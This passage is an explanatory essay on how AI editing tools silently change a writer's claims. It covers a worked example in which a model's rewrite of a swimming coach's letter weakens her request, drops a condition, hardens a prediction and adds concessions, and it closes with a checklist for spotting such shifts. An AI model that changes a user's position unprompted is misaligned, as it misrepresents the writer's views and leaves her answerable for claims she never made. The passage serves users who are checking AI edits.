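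Candidates don't fail independently, because some sentences are hard to reword faithfully and most candidates will fail on them in the same way. The check also has to catch altered claims, and judges without a checklist missed many of them in Kaliutau's experiment. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate can even favour those whose altered claims the judge missed.

This method is also slower and more expensive. Writing five candidates and comparing each with the source in both orders takes 15 model runs instead of one. Users may also like the results less, as they did when Röttger and colleagues selected drafts that stayed closer to the writer's position. If every candidate fails, the tool should return the original sentence with a note explaining why, and the user may think it has done nothing.

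Belem and colleagues also propose training on rewrites that preserve certainty, or penalising shifts during preference training. The writer's own revisions are a natural source of examples. A developer could train a model to predict a writer's final version from the first draft, or could treat edits the writer accepted as better than those they rejected. The model might learn, for example, that a writer always cuts adverbs but never conditions.

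A model trained on writers' own revisions would learn to change a writer's position unprompted, because writers sometimes change their claim between drafts or settle on one for the first time. A developer would need to remove those revisions, which requires the same comparison of claims that makes edits hard to judge. Training on edits that writers accepted has a similar flaw, because people accept text that makes them sound more confident than they are.

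A single writer also provides much less data. Ziegenbein and colleagues had 172,692 edits, but these came from thousands of people working on encyclopaedia articles and papers, where a personal stance is usually unwelcome. One person might make a few hundred edits a year, many of them in private letters that they wouldn't want a company to keep. A developer could pool revisions from many writers to teach a model to leave claims alone, and use one person's revisions only for style.

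### Checking the letter that comes back

Suppose the coach was in a hurry, asked for a full rewrite that removed the insult and corrected the number of schools, and got this:

> The outdoor pool is a valued part of our community, and its opening date deserves careful thought. While heating costs are a genuine concern, opening earlier in the summer would bring back swimming lessons, which four of the six schools in our district have lost. The trust may also wish to explore recruiting additional lifeguards. By working together, we can find a solution that balances affordability with access for everyone.

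She should read the edited letter once without looking at her draft and write down its request. At best, she could write something like "The trust should think about opening the pool earlier and perhaps hire some lifeguards." In her draft, she wrote that the trust should definitely open the pool in May if it can hire two more lifeguards. That difference is enough to reject the edited letter as it stands, but she can compare the claims one by one to find what to save.

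| Draft | Rewrite | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The writer has coached there for nine years | Missing | Restore, because it shows how she knows about the pool |
| The trust should open the pool in May | The date "deserves careful thought", and opening "earlier in the summer" would help | Restore |
| Only if it can hire two more lifeguards | It "may also wish to explore" hiring more | Restore as a condition |
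| Every school has lost its lessons | Four of the six have | Accept |
| Opening earlier may bring some lessons back | It "would bring back" lessons | Restore "may" and "some" |
| The trust spent more on a logo than heating costs | Missing, and the cost is "a genuine concern" | Restore the reply and cut the concession |
| Anyone who disagrees is an idiot | Missing | Accept |

The rewrite weakened the request and strengthened the prediction, so making the whole letter firmer or gentler wouldn't fix it. The loss of the lifeguard condition is easy to miss because the rewrite still mentions lifeguards. In the draft, the coach would have agreed that a trustee who couldn't find two lifeguards had a good reason to stay closed until July, but the rewrite treats hiring them as one more suggestion.

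When more claims need restoring than not, it is quicker and safer to return to the draft and copy over the good changes. The coach ends up with this:

> I have coached at the outdoor pool for nine years. The trust should open it in May instead of July if it can hire two more lifeguards. Four of the six schools in the district have lost their swimming lessons, and an earlier opening may bring some of them back. The trust says heating the pool costs too much, but it spent more than that last year on a new logo.

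She has used two of the model's changes, both of which she asked for. If she also wants a friendlier opening, she can add a sentence of thanks without changing any of her claims.

In a longer text, she may not have time to compare every claim. Some changes are common enough to look for first:

- a new clause with "while" or "although" that grants the other side's point
- a missing "I", or a view that now belongs to "some people" or "critics"
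- a last sentence about balance, working together or the need for more discussion
- "consider", "explore" or "may wish to" where the draft had "should"
- a general phrase in place of a date, a number or a name
- a "may", "some" or "if" that has disappeared
- a "therefore" or "because" that the writer didn't put there

None of these proves that the edit is bad. "While I understand the cost, the trust should open the pool in May" begins with a concession but still makes the full request. An edit can also be badly wrong without containing any of them, as when a model swapped the benefits and drawbacks in a student's essay about self-driving cars. The writer therefore needs to compare the sentence with the main claim to the original word by word, even if nothing on the list turns up.

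The coach can ask a second model to make the comparison, preferably giving it a list of what to check. It may also flag harmless rewording, but she can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. She should still make the final decision herself, because she will have to answer if a trustee asks why she wants the pool open in May.
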